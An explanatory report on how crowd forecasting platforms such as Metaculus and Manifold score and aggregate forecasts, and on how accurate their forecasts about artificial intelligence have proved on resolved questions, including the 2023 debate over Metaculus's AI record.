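# How accurate crowd forecasts about AI have been on questions that have resolved

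## What do crowd platforms forecast about AI, and how are the forecasts scored?

Crowd forecasting platforms are websites that gather forecasts or bets from many people and publish one continually updated number for each question, usually the probability that an event will happen. Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi all host questions about artificial intelligence. When Metaculus studied its own AI questions, it found that they covered capabilities, hardware, funding for AI laboratories, company strategy, new laws, export bans, adoption, and the popularity of research fields. Predicting an export ban takes different knowledge from predicting a benchmark score, and Metaculus warned that a good record across all of these questions does not guarantee a good forecast on any one of them.

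Every question has written rules and, if all goes well, ends in a resolution, which is the official decision on how it turned out. No one can check the crowd's forecast against the outcome until then. How accurate the forecast looks depends on the platform, the scoring rule, when the forecast was recorded, and how hard the question was.

### From many views to one number

Metaculus asks people for probabilities directly. Its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains; they compete for points, places on yearly leaderboards, medals and some cash prizes. The main published forecast, the Community Prediction, is a weighted median of each person's latest forecast. Newer forecasts get more weight: numbered from oldest to newest, forecast n has a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 100 forecasters, the ten newest forecasts hold about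 43% of the weight, so the median can shift once about ten people have reacted to some news, but one person with an unusual view hardly moves it. By default, a forecast drops out after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it, and bots do not count. Metaculus also used to compute the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%. It deprecated this second aggregate in November 2024, but older studies report both.

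Manifold is a play-money prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. Users start with 1,000 units of "mana", which Manifold does not convert to cash. Anyone can write a question, and its author resolves it; moderators overrule the author only in exceptional cases. Manifold also tried sweepstakes, but told its investors in March 2025 that it had shut them down and gone back to play money.

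A Manifold probability with little mana behind it may be one person's opinion, because a small bet can move it a lot. A trade goes first to other users' standing offers and then to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. *Maniswap*, Manifold's design note for that program, starts with a rule in which the program holds y Yes shares and n No shares, keeps their product constant, and quotes a probability of n / (y + n). With 3 Yes and 2 No shares, the probability is 40%. If somebody spends 1 mana on Yes, the pool gains one share of each kind, making 4 and 3, and the buyer takes out 2 Yes shares to bring the product back to 6. That leaves 2 Yes and 3 No shares, for a probability of 60%. In a pool a hundred times as large, the same bet would move the probability by about a quarter of a percentage point.

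Polymarket uses real money and an order book, which is a list of open offers to buy and sell. The site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. If the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents and the lowest asking price is 40, it shows 37%, although traders may not be able to buy or sell at 37 cents. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old in a quiet market. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, describes Polymarket as a decentralized blockchain exchange open to pseudonymous traders around the world.

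Kalshi also uses real money, and is overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator. A Yes contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so Kalshi treats a price of 63 cents as a probability of about 63%. If one user pays 60 cents for Yes and another pays 40 cents for No, their payments add up to the dollar that one of them will collect (Kalshi, *How are prices calculated?*). In practice the two quoted prices may not add up to a dollar, because of fees, uneven trading on the two sides, or traders who hold one side as a hedge. AI is a small part of Kalshi's trading. The magazine Asterisk (2026) reported that sports made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and found about 25 million dollars of volume, on Kalshi and Polymarket, in questions about which laboratory would have the top model on a given date.

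A median forecast of 70% and a market price of 70% mean different things. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts but otherwise counts each forecaster equally, while in a market, people who trade more move the price more. Le notes that economists have shown that a price need not equal the traders' average belief.

### Yes-or-no, number and date questions

Most AI questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline. One Manifold user asked whether Anthropic would publicly acknowledge a serious degradation of its model Claude Opus 4.5 by 29 February 2026 (a date that does not exist). The market had 27 traders, and Accrue's *lil’ twix* page, which tracks that user's questions, lists it as resolved with the probability at 1%. Questions like this are harder to settle than they look, because someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement and how bad a serious degradation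 is. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote detailed criteria for settling another yes-or-no question, whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

Numeric questions ask for a quantity, such as a benchmark score or the money a laboratory raises. Forecasters answer with a probability distribution over a range of values. Metaculus gives the example of a question about average weekly US jobless claims in July 2021, which resolved at 395,000.

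A date question works the same way, except that forecasters predict a date. Metaculus gives the example of a question on when the World Health Organization would next declare an international public health emergency, which resolved as 23 July 2022. The best-known date question in AI asks when somebody will build, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. If the range has an open end, the answer may fall outside it. For example, a question on the first flight of a SpaceX booster resolved only as "later than 29 March 2022", the last date on its scale. Such an answer shows that the crowd's range was too early or too late, but not by how much.

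Polymarket and Kalshi trade yes-or-no contracts, so they split a question with several possible answers into a group of related contracts, called an event. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI is one example. It settles by the ranking on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Asterisk objects that AI experts do not regard such votes as a credible measure. The traders are forecasting a leaderboard, which they may do very well without knowing much about which model is better.

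Some questions never get an answer, and records of accuracy leave them out. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 that explained its news feed recommendations, then learned that the feature had existed before the question opened. It closed the question without a yes or a no, and nobody received a score. Since April 2023, Metaculus has called a question "annulled" when its wording or assumptions fail, and "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear. Manifold can cancel a market and return the mana, or resolve it to a percentage between No and Yes. A rule that Kalshi filed in 2024 lets the exchange set a fair split of the money when missing data leave the outcome open.

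### Scores for yes-or-no questions

Both of the common scoring rules for yes-or-no questions are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that scoring forecasters by the probability they put on the true outcome (0.8 for an 80% forecast that comes true) would instead reward exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, someone who honestly answers 17% earns 0.72 on average under that rule, while someone who answers 5% earns 0.80.

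The first is the Brier score. Write p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is better than the average of 0.33 from picking probabilities at random.

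The second rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p) if the answer is yes, ln(1 − p) if it is no

Here higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The two rules differ most at the extremes:

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
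| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99.9% gets almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 99%, but its log score is 2.3 points worse. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters. But one disastrous forecast can dominate an average log score, and this is a real possibility with only a few dozen AI questions.

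Metaculus's site uses two scores based on the log score, called Baseline and Peer. The Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to the true outcome. A 50% forecast gets 0, a perfect forecast gets 100, and an 80% forecast gets 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the other forecasters on the same question. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so they compare forecasters with each other but don't measure how well the group did as a whole.

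### Scores for numbers and dates

For a number or a date the log score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve, the density, at the true answer. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, uses the whole curve. Rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1, let F(x) be the probability the forecaster gave to the answer being at or below x, and let o be the true answer. Then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

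where the term in braces is 1 if the answer is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. In words: turn the number question into every possible yes-or-no question of the form "will the answer be at most x?", work out the Brier score of each, and average them. Lower is better.

Suppose a question asks for a benchmark score between 0 and 100, and a forecaster spreads all of the probability evenly between 40 and 60. If the model scores 50, the CRPS is about 0.017, which is excellent. If it scores 61, the CRPS is 0.077, and if it scores 99, the CRPS is 0.457. The log score is the same in the last two cases, because the forecaster gave both answers a density of zero. (It would be minus infinity, except that Metaculus adds a small floor of 0.01 to every curve.) *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, calls the log score "local" and CRPS "global" because of this difference. The choice matters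 for AI forecasts because, if a milestone happens in late 2026, a crowd that expected it in 2027 has made a much smaller mistake than one that expected it in 2045, and only CRPS reliably reflects that.

Metaculus treats CRPS and Brier scores as roughly comparable, since CRPS is an average of Brier scores. But an uninformed forecast scores differently under the two. On a numeric question, a flat curve, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, has a CRPS of 0.083 if the answer falls in the exact middle and 0.333 if it falls at either end. If answers were spread evenly across the range, the average would be 0.167. On Metaculus's AI questions, the flat curve scored 0.172. On a yes-or-no question, an uninformed forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. A crowd with a CRPS of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.20 has therefore not necessarily done better on numeric questions than on yes-or-no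 questions.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual check is to sort past forecasts into probability bands and compare the average forecast in each band with the share of questions that resolved yes. With few questions, each band contains only a few, so the comparison is mostly noise.

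Logistic recalibration squeezes the same information into two numbers. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). One fits the line

logit(actual frequency) = a + b × logit(price)

to a large set of past prices and outcomes. The intercept a picks up a general tilt towards yes or no. The slope b shows whether prices are too timid or too bold. If a is near zero, a slope of 1 means good calibration, and a slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%: likely events happen even more often than their prices imply, and unlikely ones even less often. The traditional name for that pattern is favourite-longshot bias. A slope below 1 means prices are too extreme.

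Le estimated a slope of 1.83 for political contracts on Kalshi between a week and a month before they closed. With that slope and no tilt, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a real frequency of about 83%, and 30 cents to about 17%. For weather contracts in their last hour, the slope was 0.69, and 70 cents corresponded to about 64%. None of Le's six Kalshi categories is AI or technology, so these slopes cannot be used to correct AI prices. They do show that the same price on one exchange can correspond to different real frequencies, depending on the subject and the time left. Averaged over categories and trade sizes, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before closing. Le fits the line to trades rather than questions, so a heavily traded contract counts thousands of times although it has only one outcome.

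### Base rates and skill

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 32 of 100 questions resolve yes, so the base rate, the share that resolved yes, is 32%. Someone who answered "32%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which events to expect.

This dull forecast still gets a respectable Brier score. If b now stands for the base rate, always forecasting b scores b × (1 − b), here 0.32 × 0.68, or about 0.218. That already beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A crowd that scored 0.18 on the same questions has to be judged against it, and the skill score does so:

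skill score = 1 − (forecast's score / reference score) = 1 − 0.18 / 0.218 ≈ 0.17

The crowd's error was about 17% lower than the reference forecast's, which gives it a skill score of about 0.17. A score of 0 means no improvement on the reference, 1 means perfect forecasts, and a negative score means the crowd did worse than the reference. Measured against the 50% forecast instead, the same crowd forecasts have a skill score of 0.28, so anyone quoting a skill score should say which baseline it uses.

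A crowd earns skill by giving higher probabilities to the questions that are more likely to come true. For example, a crowd might give 10% to fifty of the hundred questions and 54% to the other fifty. If five of the first group and 27 of the second come true, this crowd is as well calibrated as the one that always says 32%, but its Brier score is 0.169 and its skill score is 0.22.

The base-rate reference is somewhat unfair, because nobody knows the base rate until the questions have resolved. A forecaster who had to guess it before then would do a little worse. AI forecasts can also be compared with more demanding references, such as a trend line through past benchmark scores, which uses only information available when the crowd made its forecast.

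### The moment of scoring

A platform's forecast can change over weeks or years, so its score depends on which forecasts are counted and how they are combined. For example, a question might be open for 100 days and resolve yes, with the crowd at 40% for the first 40 days, 70% for the next 40, and 95% for the last 20. The crowd could correctly be given a Brier score of 0.36 at the opening, 0.09 at the midpoint, 0.0025 at the close, or 0.18 averaged over the whole period.

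Forecasts look most accurate when scored at the close, but that score is often the least useful because the event may have effectively happened by then. Kalshi notes that prices can move to 99 cents or 1 cent before the formal resolution. Asterisk used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement, which fixes the time between forecast and answer but leaves a market that lasted only two months out of the 90-day figures. In its study of AI questions, Metaculus averaged over time, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. This average mixes long-range guesses with near-certainties, in proportions that depend on how long each question stayed open.

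A question such as "Will a model pass this test by December?" can resolve yes in February, but it can resolve no only in December. If scoring stopped at resolution, people could start near 100%, score well if the event came early, and lower their forecasts as the deadline approached. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores up to the scheduled close and counting each day after an early resolution as zero. As a result, someone who holds 80% from the start on a year-long question that resolves yes after two months gets about +11 on the Baseline scale, because the +68 counts for only a sixth of the year. Had the event not happened, the same forecast held all year would have scored −132. So when an AI milestone arrives well before the deadline, a forecast that was right from the start can get only a small positive score.

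### Easy and hard questions

Even a perfect forecaster gets a bad Brier score on unpredictable questions. If an event truly has probability p, and the forecaster says p, the expected score is p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and 0.24 for one with a 60% chance. Metaculus used this point to defend its AI record, noting that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability lay between roughly 30% and 70%. The argument is correct, but nobody observes the true probabilities, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a mediocre result comes from hard questions or poor forecasting.

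The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one crowd answers only questions with a true probability of 90% and always says 80%. Its expected Brier score is 0.10. A second crowd that answers only questions with a true probability of 60%, and correctly says 60% each time, has an expected score of 0.24. Ranking by raw scores would put the first crowd ahead, even though its forecasts are less accurate.

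In Le's data from Kalshi, 24% of weather contracts resolved yes, against 41% of sports contracts. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.18 on weather and 0.24 on sports, without using any information about individual contracts. This method can score even lower on events with many contracts. If ten laboratories each have a contract for "top model this month" and exactly one can win, forecasting 10% for each scores 0.09 and requires no knowledge of AI. The ten contracts also share a single outcome, so they provide far less information than ten separate questions would.

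Skill scores only partly solve the problem. They compare a forecast with a reference forecast on the same questions, but a base rate doesn't measure how predictable the individual events were. A sound comparison requires two forecasts on the same question at the same time, which is seldom possible for the big platforms. Asterisk wanted to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold and Metaculus but found too few questions in common, so it compared similar markets on a single platform over time.

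## How accurate has Metaculus been on AI questions?

Nearly all the published scores for Metaculus's AI forecasts come from an argument in the spring of 2023. That March, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum cited figures from Metaculus's track-record page. The Community Prediction, averaged over the time that questions were open, had a Brier score of 0.126 on all yes-or-no questions but 0.237 on those in the "artificial intelligence" category. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25, so the post concluded that the crowd's AI forecasts were close to random.

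Metaculus replied in May with a study of all its resolved AI questions. Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 for the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions and rejected the phrase "near chance". Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, later summarised the reply as showing results significantly better than chance, but only marginally better than the March post had claimed. The post and the study differed mainly over which questions to count and what a forecast made with no knowledge would have scored.

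### Which questions, and compared with what?

Metaculus objected that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. But the category "artificial intelligence" held 46 resolved yes-or-no questions, out of 64 in all of Metaculus's AI categories together. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, an April 2023 follow-up on the same forum, has scores for both sets, which differ by a few thousandths from the March and May figures:

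| Category | Resolved questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Past-frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
| AI and machine learning | 45 | 0.210 | 0.166 | 0.248 |
| AI milestones | 7 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 0.200 |
| AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.203 | 0.051 | 0.144 |
| Any AI category | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0.248 |
| All Metaculus questions | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.247 |

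(Some questions belong to more than one category.) The Community Prediction's score improves from 0.234 to 0.210 when the other 18 AI questions are included, so it must have averaged about 0.15 on those 18. The score for the larger set is the better one to quote because those 18 are also about AI, but a score that changes this much after adding 18 questions is not very reliable.

The two sides also defined "chance" differently. Metaculus compared its crowd with someone who always says 50% and with someone who picks probabilities at random. The March post also used the base rate. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions it examined in the "artificial intelligence" category had resolved yes. Forecasting that number for every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd, although no forecaster could have known that percentage beforehand.

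The last column of the table compares the Community Prediction with a fairer baseline, a rule that bases each forecast only on how often earlier questions in the same categories had resolved yes. These scores cover somewhat fewer questions (56 on AI and 1,372 overall) because the author left out questions that Metaculus published in groups. Against this rule, the Community Prediction had a skill score of about 0.15 on AI questions and 0.49 on all questions. In the two series with seven questions each, it did worse than the rule.

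Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most, which could explain the gap. The rule's score can't show whether this is true, because the rule uses only past frequencies and would score equally badly on easy and hard questions if about half of each resolved yes.

A crowd could get these scores by putting the same probability on the right answer every time. It would score 0.21 with 54% and about 0.13 with 64%. According to the April post, replacing 50% with 54% in a calculation rarely changes a decision, but the benefit on individual questions is larger than this average implies.

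### The May 2023 study

Metaculus (2023), published on 30 May, was written by three of the company's employees, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, so the company was assessing its own accuracy. A reader who pointed to the conflict of interest and asked for the data and code was directed to Metaculus's public data interface and offered the code, which was part of a larger project and "a bit of a mess".

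The authors counted a question as AI-related if it belonged to any of four categories. The skill scores in this table follow from their figures, with the uninformed forecast as the reference:

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | 64 | 88 |
| Individual forecasts | 10,497 | 13,683 |
| Forecasters | 2,052 | 1,114 |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
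| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| Skill of the Community Prediction | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Skill of the Metaculus Prediction | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Both aggregates beat the uninformed forecast on both kinds of question, and by much more on numbers and dates.

### Does the simulation answer the charge?

Metaculus based its main statistical argument on a simulation. It treated the average Community Prediction on each of the 64 yes-or-no questions as the true probability and drew random outcomes many times. In nearly a quarter of the runs, this perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207. Metaculus concluded that the data were not enough to rule out perfect calibration, and that nobody could therefore call the crowd "near chance". It also drew 50% confidence intervals around the observed frequencies in its calibration chart. About half of them included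 the value that perfect calibration would give, as one would expect from a calibrated crowd.

The first part of the conclusion is right, but weak, as a simplified example shows. If the crowd had said 25% on all 64 questions, and that was the correct probability, about 16 should resolve yes, and the expected Brier score would be 0.1875. But about 23% of the time, 19 or more would resolve yes by chance, pushing the score above 0.207. That percentage is close to what Metaculus found with its real forecasts.

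Now suppose that the crowd's forecasts were ten percentage points too low on all 64 questions, and that such events really happen 35% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, at least 23 questions would have to resolve yes to reject calibration. That would happen only about half the time, so the crowd would still pass the test about half the time. The simulation shows that nobody had proved miscalibration.

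Good calibration doesn't show that forecasts are better than chance, because a crowd that gave the base rate for every question would be perfectly calibrated and still near chance. A comparison with uninformed forecasts is better evidence, and there the crowd's score of 0.207 beats 0.25. Metaculus estimated the odds that luck explained such a result only for questions about numbers and dates, where it put them below one in a thousand. It acknowledged that luck could more easily explain the result on yes-or-no questions.

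The simulation also treats the 64 outcomes as independent. AI questions often depend on the same things, such as the supply of chips or one unexpectedly strong model, so a crowd that misjudges one of these will miss several questions together. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* (2024) acknowledges the general problem and lists AI progress among the topics whose questions are highly correlated. Allowing for correlation would spread out the simulated scores. This would make a score of 0.207 even easier to reconcile with perfect calibration, but less informative about how good the crowd was. The one-in-a-thousand figure for numbers and dates would become less impressive for the same reason.

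### Numbers and dates

A skill score of 0.44 is the best result in the study, but the uninformed forecast, a flat curve over the question's whole range, was easy to beat. For example, if a question asks for the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model has already reached 60, the flat forecast puts 60% of its probability on scores below the current record. Anyone who looks up that record can do better without any insight into where AI is going.

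The comparison between the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction also depends on the scoring rule. Under CRPS they were nearly level, with the Community Prediction slightly ahead. A reader of the study noticed a wider gap under the log score, where the Community Prediction scored 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.842 (higher is better). Metaculus attributed this to overconfidence, which the log score penalizes more heavily. The crowd had been overconfident on its worst AI questions of this kind, and the Metaculus Prediction made this worse by sharpening the forecasts further. The crowd's good average CRPS therefore includes some questions on which it was confidently wrong.

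Metaculus did not publish a CRPS for the other topics in the study, so it is unclear whether the crowd's numeric forecasts were also worse on AI, as its yes-or-no forecasts were.

### Forecasts made months or years ahead

An average over a question's whole life includes the last days, when the answer may be obvious. A commenter on the March post asked how the crowd had done further in advance, and the post's author replied with these Brier scores from the track-record page:

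| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | All questions | Community, all | Metaculus Prediction, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
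| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |

A year ahead, the Community Prediction had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.254 on AI questions, compared with 0.145 on questions of all kinds. Forecasting 50% on every AI question would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The Metaculus Prediction was about as accurate on AI questions (0.107) as on everything else (0.111).

The average Brier score of 0.254 comes from only thirteen questions, so one outcome can change it a lot. If the crowd was at 80% on one of them, the opposite outcome on that question would have changed the average by 0.046, to about 0.21 or 0.30.

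The rows also contain different questions, since only questions open for at least a year can appear in the one-year row. This is probably why the Metaculus Prediction seems more accurate on AI questions a year ahead (a Brier score of 0.107) than a month ahead (0.142). People are unlikely to have known more about these events a year before than a month before. Across all of Metaculus, questions that stay open longer resolve yes somewhat less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get.

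The crowd also did poorly in the top row, which has the most questions. Even at resolution, the Community Prediction scored 0.198 on AI, more than twice its score on all questions, and worse than its score on all questions three years ahead. Part of the reason may be that some AI questions closed to new forecasts well before their outcomes were known, which would have kept the crowd from updating on later news.

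### What did weighting the forecasters add?

On yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus Prediction was clearly better than the simple median, but how much better is uncertain. The April post gives 0.160 for the 64 questions, while Metaculus's own study gives 0.182, and neither explains why the two figures differ. The April post also gives 0.182 for forecasts made a tenth of the way through the time a question was open, though the match may be a coincidence. On all questions, the advantage was tiny, 0.122 against 0.127.

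Unlike the median, the Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good records and moved the combined forecast away from 50%. The weighting probably accounts for most of the improvement at one year, from 0.254 to 0.107 on 13 questions. Moving a forecast away from 50% can't change which side of 50% it is on, and it makes forecasts on the wrong side worse. With a score of 0.254, the median had too many forecasts on the wrong side, or too close to 50%, for a modest adjustment alone to be likely to lower the score to 0.107.

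In *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee tested whether a small panel of the best forecasters would be more accurate than the whole crowd. The analysis covered 1,033 yes-or-no questions of all kinds, each with at least 50 forecasters. For each question, it ranked forecasters by their record up to that point, took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and combined their forecasts in the same way as the Community Prediction.

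None of these panels clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with 100 or more forecasters they did worse on average. The top five forecasters were less accurate than everyone else combined. Removing the forecasters with the worst records didn't help either, perhaps because the ranking placed newcomers near the bottom, so they were removed too. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the other methods in most comparisons. The employee guessed that it gained from giving good forecasters more weight without discarding the others, from moving forecasts away from 50%, and from using a more sophisticated way of combining forecasts than taking the median. The analysis did not measure these effects separately.

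This doesn't explain why the weighting should have helped so much more on AI. One possibility is that AI questions attract many enthusiastic but less accurate forecasters. Among the 33 AI questions in the March post, those with more forecasts tended to have worse scores (a correlation of 0.32, with a p-value of 0.07), which is weak evidence for this. But scores had almost no correlation with the number of forecasters, and the post tested 17 such relationships, so one or two this strong could easily occur by chance.

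In late 2024, Metaculus retired the aggregate with the better record on yes-or-no questions about AI. Its past values are now visible only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer, and anyone who opens such a question today sees the Community Prediction instead. Across all topics, little accuracy seems to have been lost. On questions that resolved in 2021, the retired aggregate scored 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108. The loss may be larger on AI questions.

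### Has anyone published newer scores?

All the questions in these analyses had resolved by May 2023, only half a year after the release of ChatGPT. A search found no more recent score covering only AI questions. Metaculus's later publications have focused more on how well AI systems forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, for example, draws on 11 analyses, most of them by Metaculus, which compare bots with professional forecasters or examine what makes a bot accurate. They don't score the human crowd on AI questions.

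The nearest substitute comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of whether language models share the same forecasting errors. Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved on Metaculus between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters each. The Community Prediction's Brier score was 0.084. If Spiro's data hold each question's final forecast, this score is more comparable to the 0.092 that Metaculus reported for forecasts at resolution than to the 0.127 of 2023, so the drop from 0.127 may not reflect an improvement. The score also covers all topics, not just AI.

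Spiro breaks down the results by topic, but only for the direction of the errors. The crowd's probabilities were on average 25 percentage points too high on 16 technology questions that resolved before November 2022, and 8 points too low on eight that resolved later. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have noticed that language models were overconfident about technology and corrected for it, but also warns that the change may be noise. With eight questions, a single different outcome would move the average by 12.5 points, enough to turn "too low" into "too high". "Technology" is also a broad label, which a language model assigned to the questions, and Spiro gives no separate figure for AI.

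## How accurate are Manifold's AI markets?

Metaculus's published AI scores cover 64 yes-or-no questions, all resolved by May 2023. Manifold has resolved thousands of AI markets, and the most detailed scores for them come from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (Expertium, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous programmer. Expertium has since announced in the comments plans to withdraw the post, because its filters relied on facts that nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Searches in December 2026 found no corrected version.

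All the figures from this study are therefore provisional. Comparisons between topics are probably more reliable than the scores themselves, because Expertium applied the same filters to every topic. However, the filters will have removed more markets from topics where many markets were short or had little trading.

### Three prices for each market

Expertium had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, download Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets, except the cancelled ones. It took each market's price three days after opening, halfway between opening and resolution, and three days before resolution. Expertium dropped markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, which removed about a third of the total.

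The study also gives skill scores for the 100 topics with the most markets, measured against a forecast of each topic's own base rate. Topics are tags, so one market can count towards several. Of the 4,215 markets tagged "ai", 31.8% resolved yes, and the skill scores at the three moments were 0.165, 0.312 and 0.637.

Running the skill formula backwards turns these into Brier scores. Always forecasting 31.8% would have scored 0.318 × 0.682 ≈ 0.217, and the market's score is that number times one minus the skill:

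| Moment | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Three days after opening | 0.217 × (1 − 0.165) | 0.181 |
| Midpoint | 0.217 × (1 − 0.312) | 0.149 |
| Three days before resolution | 0.217 × (1 − 0.637) | 0.079 |

A crowd that always put 57% on the right answer would get the first score. It would need 61% for the second and 72% for the third. Actual prices vary much more. Across Manifold as a whole, late prices cluster near 0% and 100%, so most of them put more than 72% on the right answer, and a minority are badly wrong.

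Manifold's midpoint score of 0.149 is not comparable to the 0.207 that Metaculus reported for its own AI questions. The questions are different, most of Manifold's resolved later, and Metaculus averaged its score over the whole time a question was open.

### AI beside other topics

The table is sorted by skill three days after opening. The last column is calculated from the study's figures in the same way as above.

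| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved yes | Skill, early | Skill, midpoint | Skill, late | Brier, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 | 0.161 |
| us-politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 | 0.171 |
| openai | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 | 0.172 |
| science | 1,291 | 29.2% | 0.205 | 0.366 | 0.641 | 0.164 |
| sports | 3,412 | 41.3% | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 | 0.201 |
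| **ai** | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 | 0.181 |
| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 | 0.196 |
| economics | 3,099 | 40.3% | 0.151 | 0.302 | 0.590 | 0.204 |
| ai-impacts | 393 | 30.5% | 0.127 | 0.308 | 0.587 | 0.185 |
| llms | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 | 0.198 |
| ai-safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 | 0.164 |
| geopolitics | 780 | 21.2% | 0.092 | 0.255 | 0.627 | 0.152 |
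| mathematics | 400 | 34.7% | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.215 |

AI ranked 42nd of the 100 topics for early skill, about level with sports and economics, behind US politics and science, and ahead of geopolitics. Three days before resolution, it was still close to science and had moved well ahead of sports, where the result of a match is often uncertain until it is played.

So AI doesn't look unusually hard to forecast on Manifold. It did on Metaculus, where the skill score against a rule based on past frequencies was 0.15 for AI and 0.49 for all questions. The 64 Metaculus questions may have been an unlucky or difficult set. Or Manifold's forecasts on other subjects may be less accurate than Metaculus's, which would make AI look average by comparison.

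Ranking the topics by Brier score would have put them in a different order. Geopolitics has the best early Brier score in the table but nearly the worst early skill, because only 21% of its markets resolved yes, so a low probability was a good forecast for most of them. Science and AI safety both have a Brier score of 0.164, but the science markets had almost twice the skill.

### Why do AI topics differ so much?

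The ChatGPT topic ranked third of 100, AI safety 80th and mathematics 95th. Expertium calls the gap between ChatGPT and AI safety a mystery. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it. If markets were independent, the skill score of a topic with about 330 markets would have a sampling error of roughly 0.05, and ChatGPT leads the similarly sized "llms" topic by 0.19. But the real error is larger, because markets about one product often depend on the same few announcements.

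The study did not test any explanation, so the following explanations are conjecture. Questions about a company may be easier to forecast because executives give interviews, products leak, and a firm that has released something every few months will probably do so again. Many Manifold users also follow OpenAI closely. However, the Tesla topic came 92nd, with an early skill of 0.073, and Apple and SpaceX scored only about 0.18, so being about a well-known company can't be enough to make a question easy.

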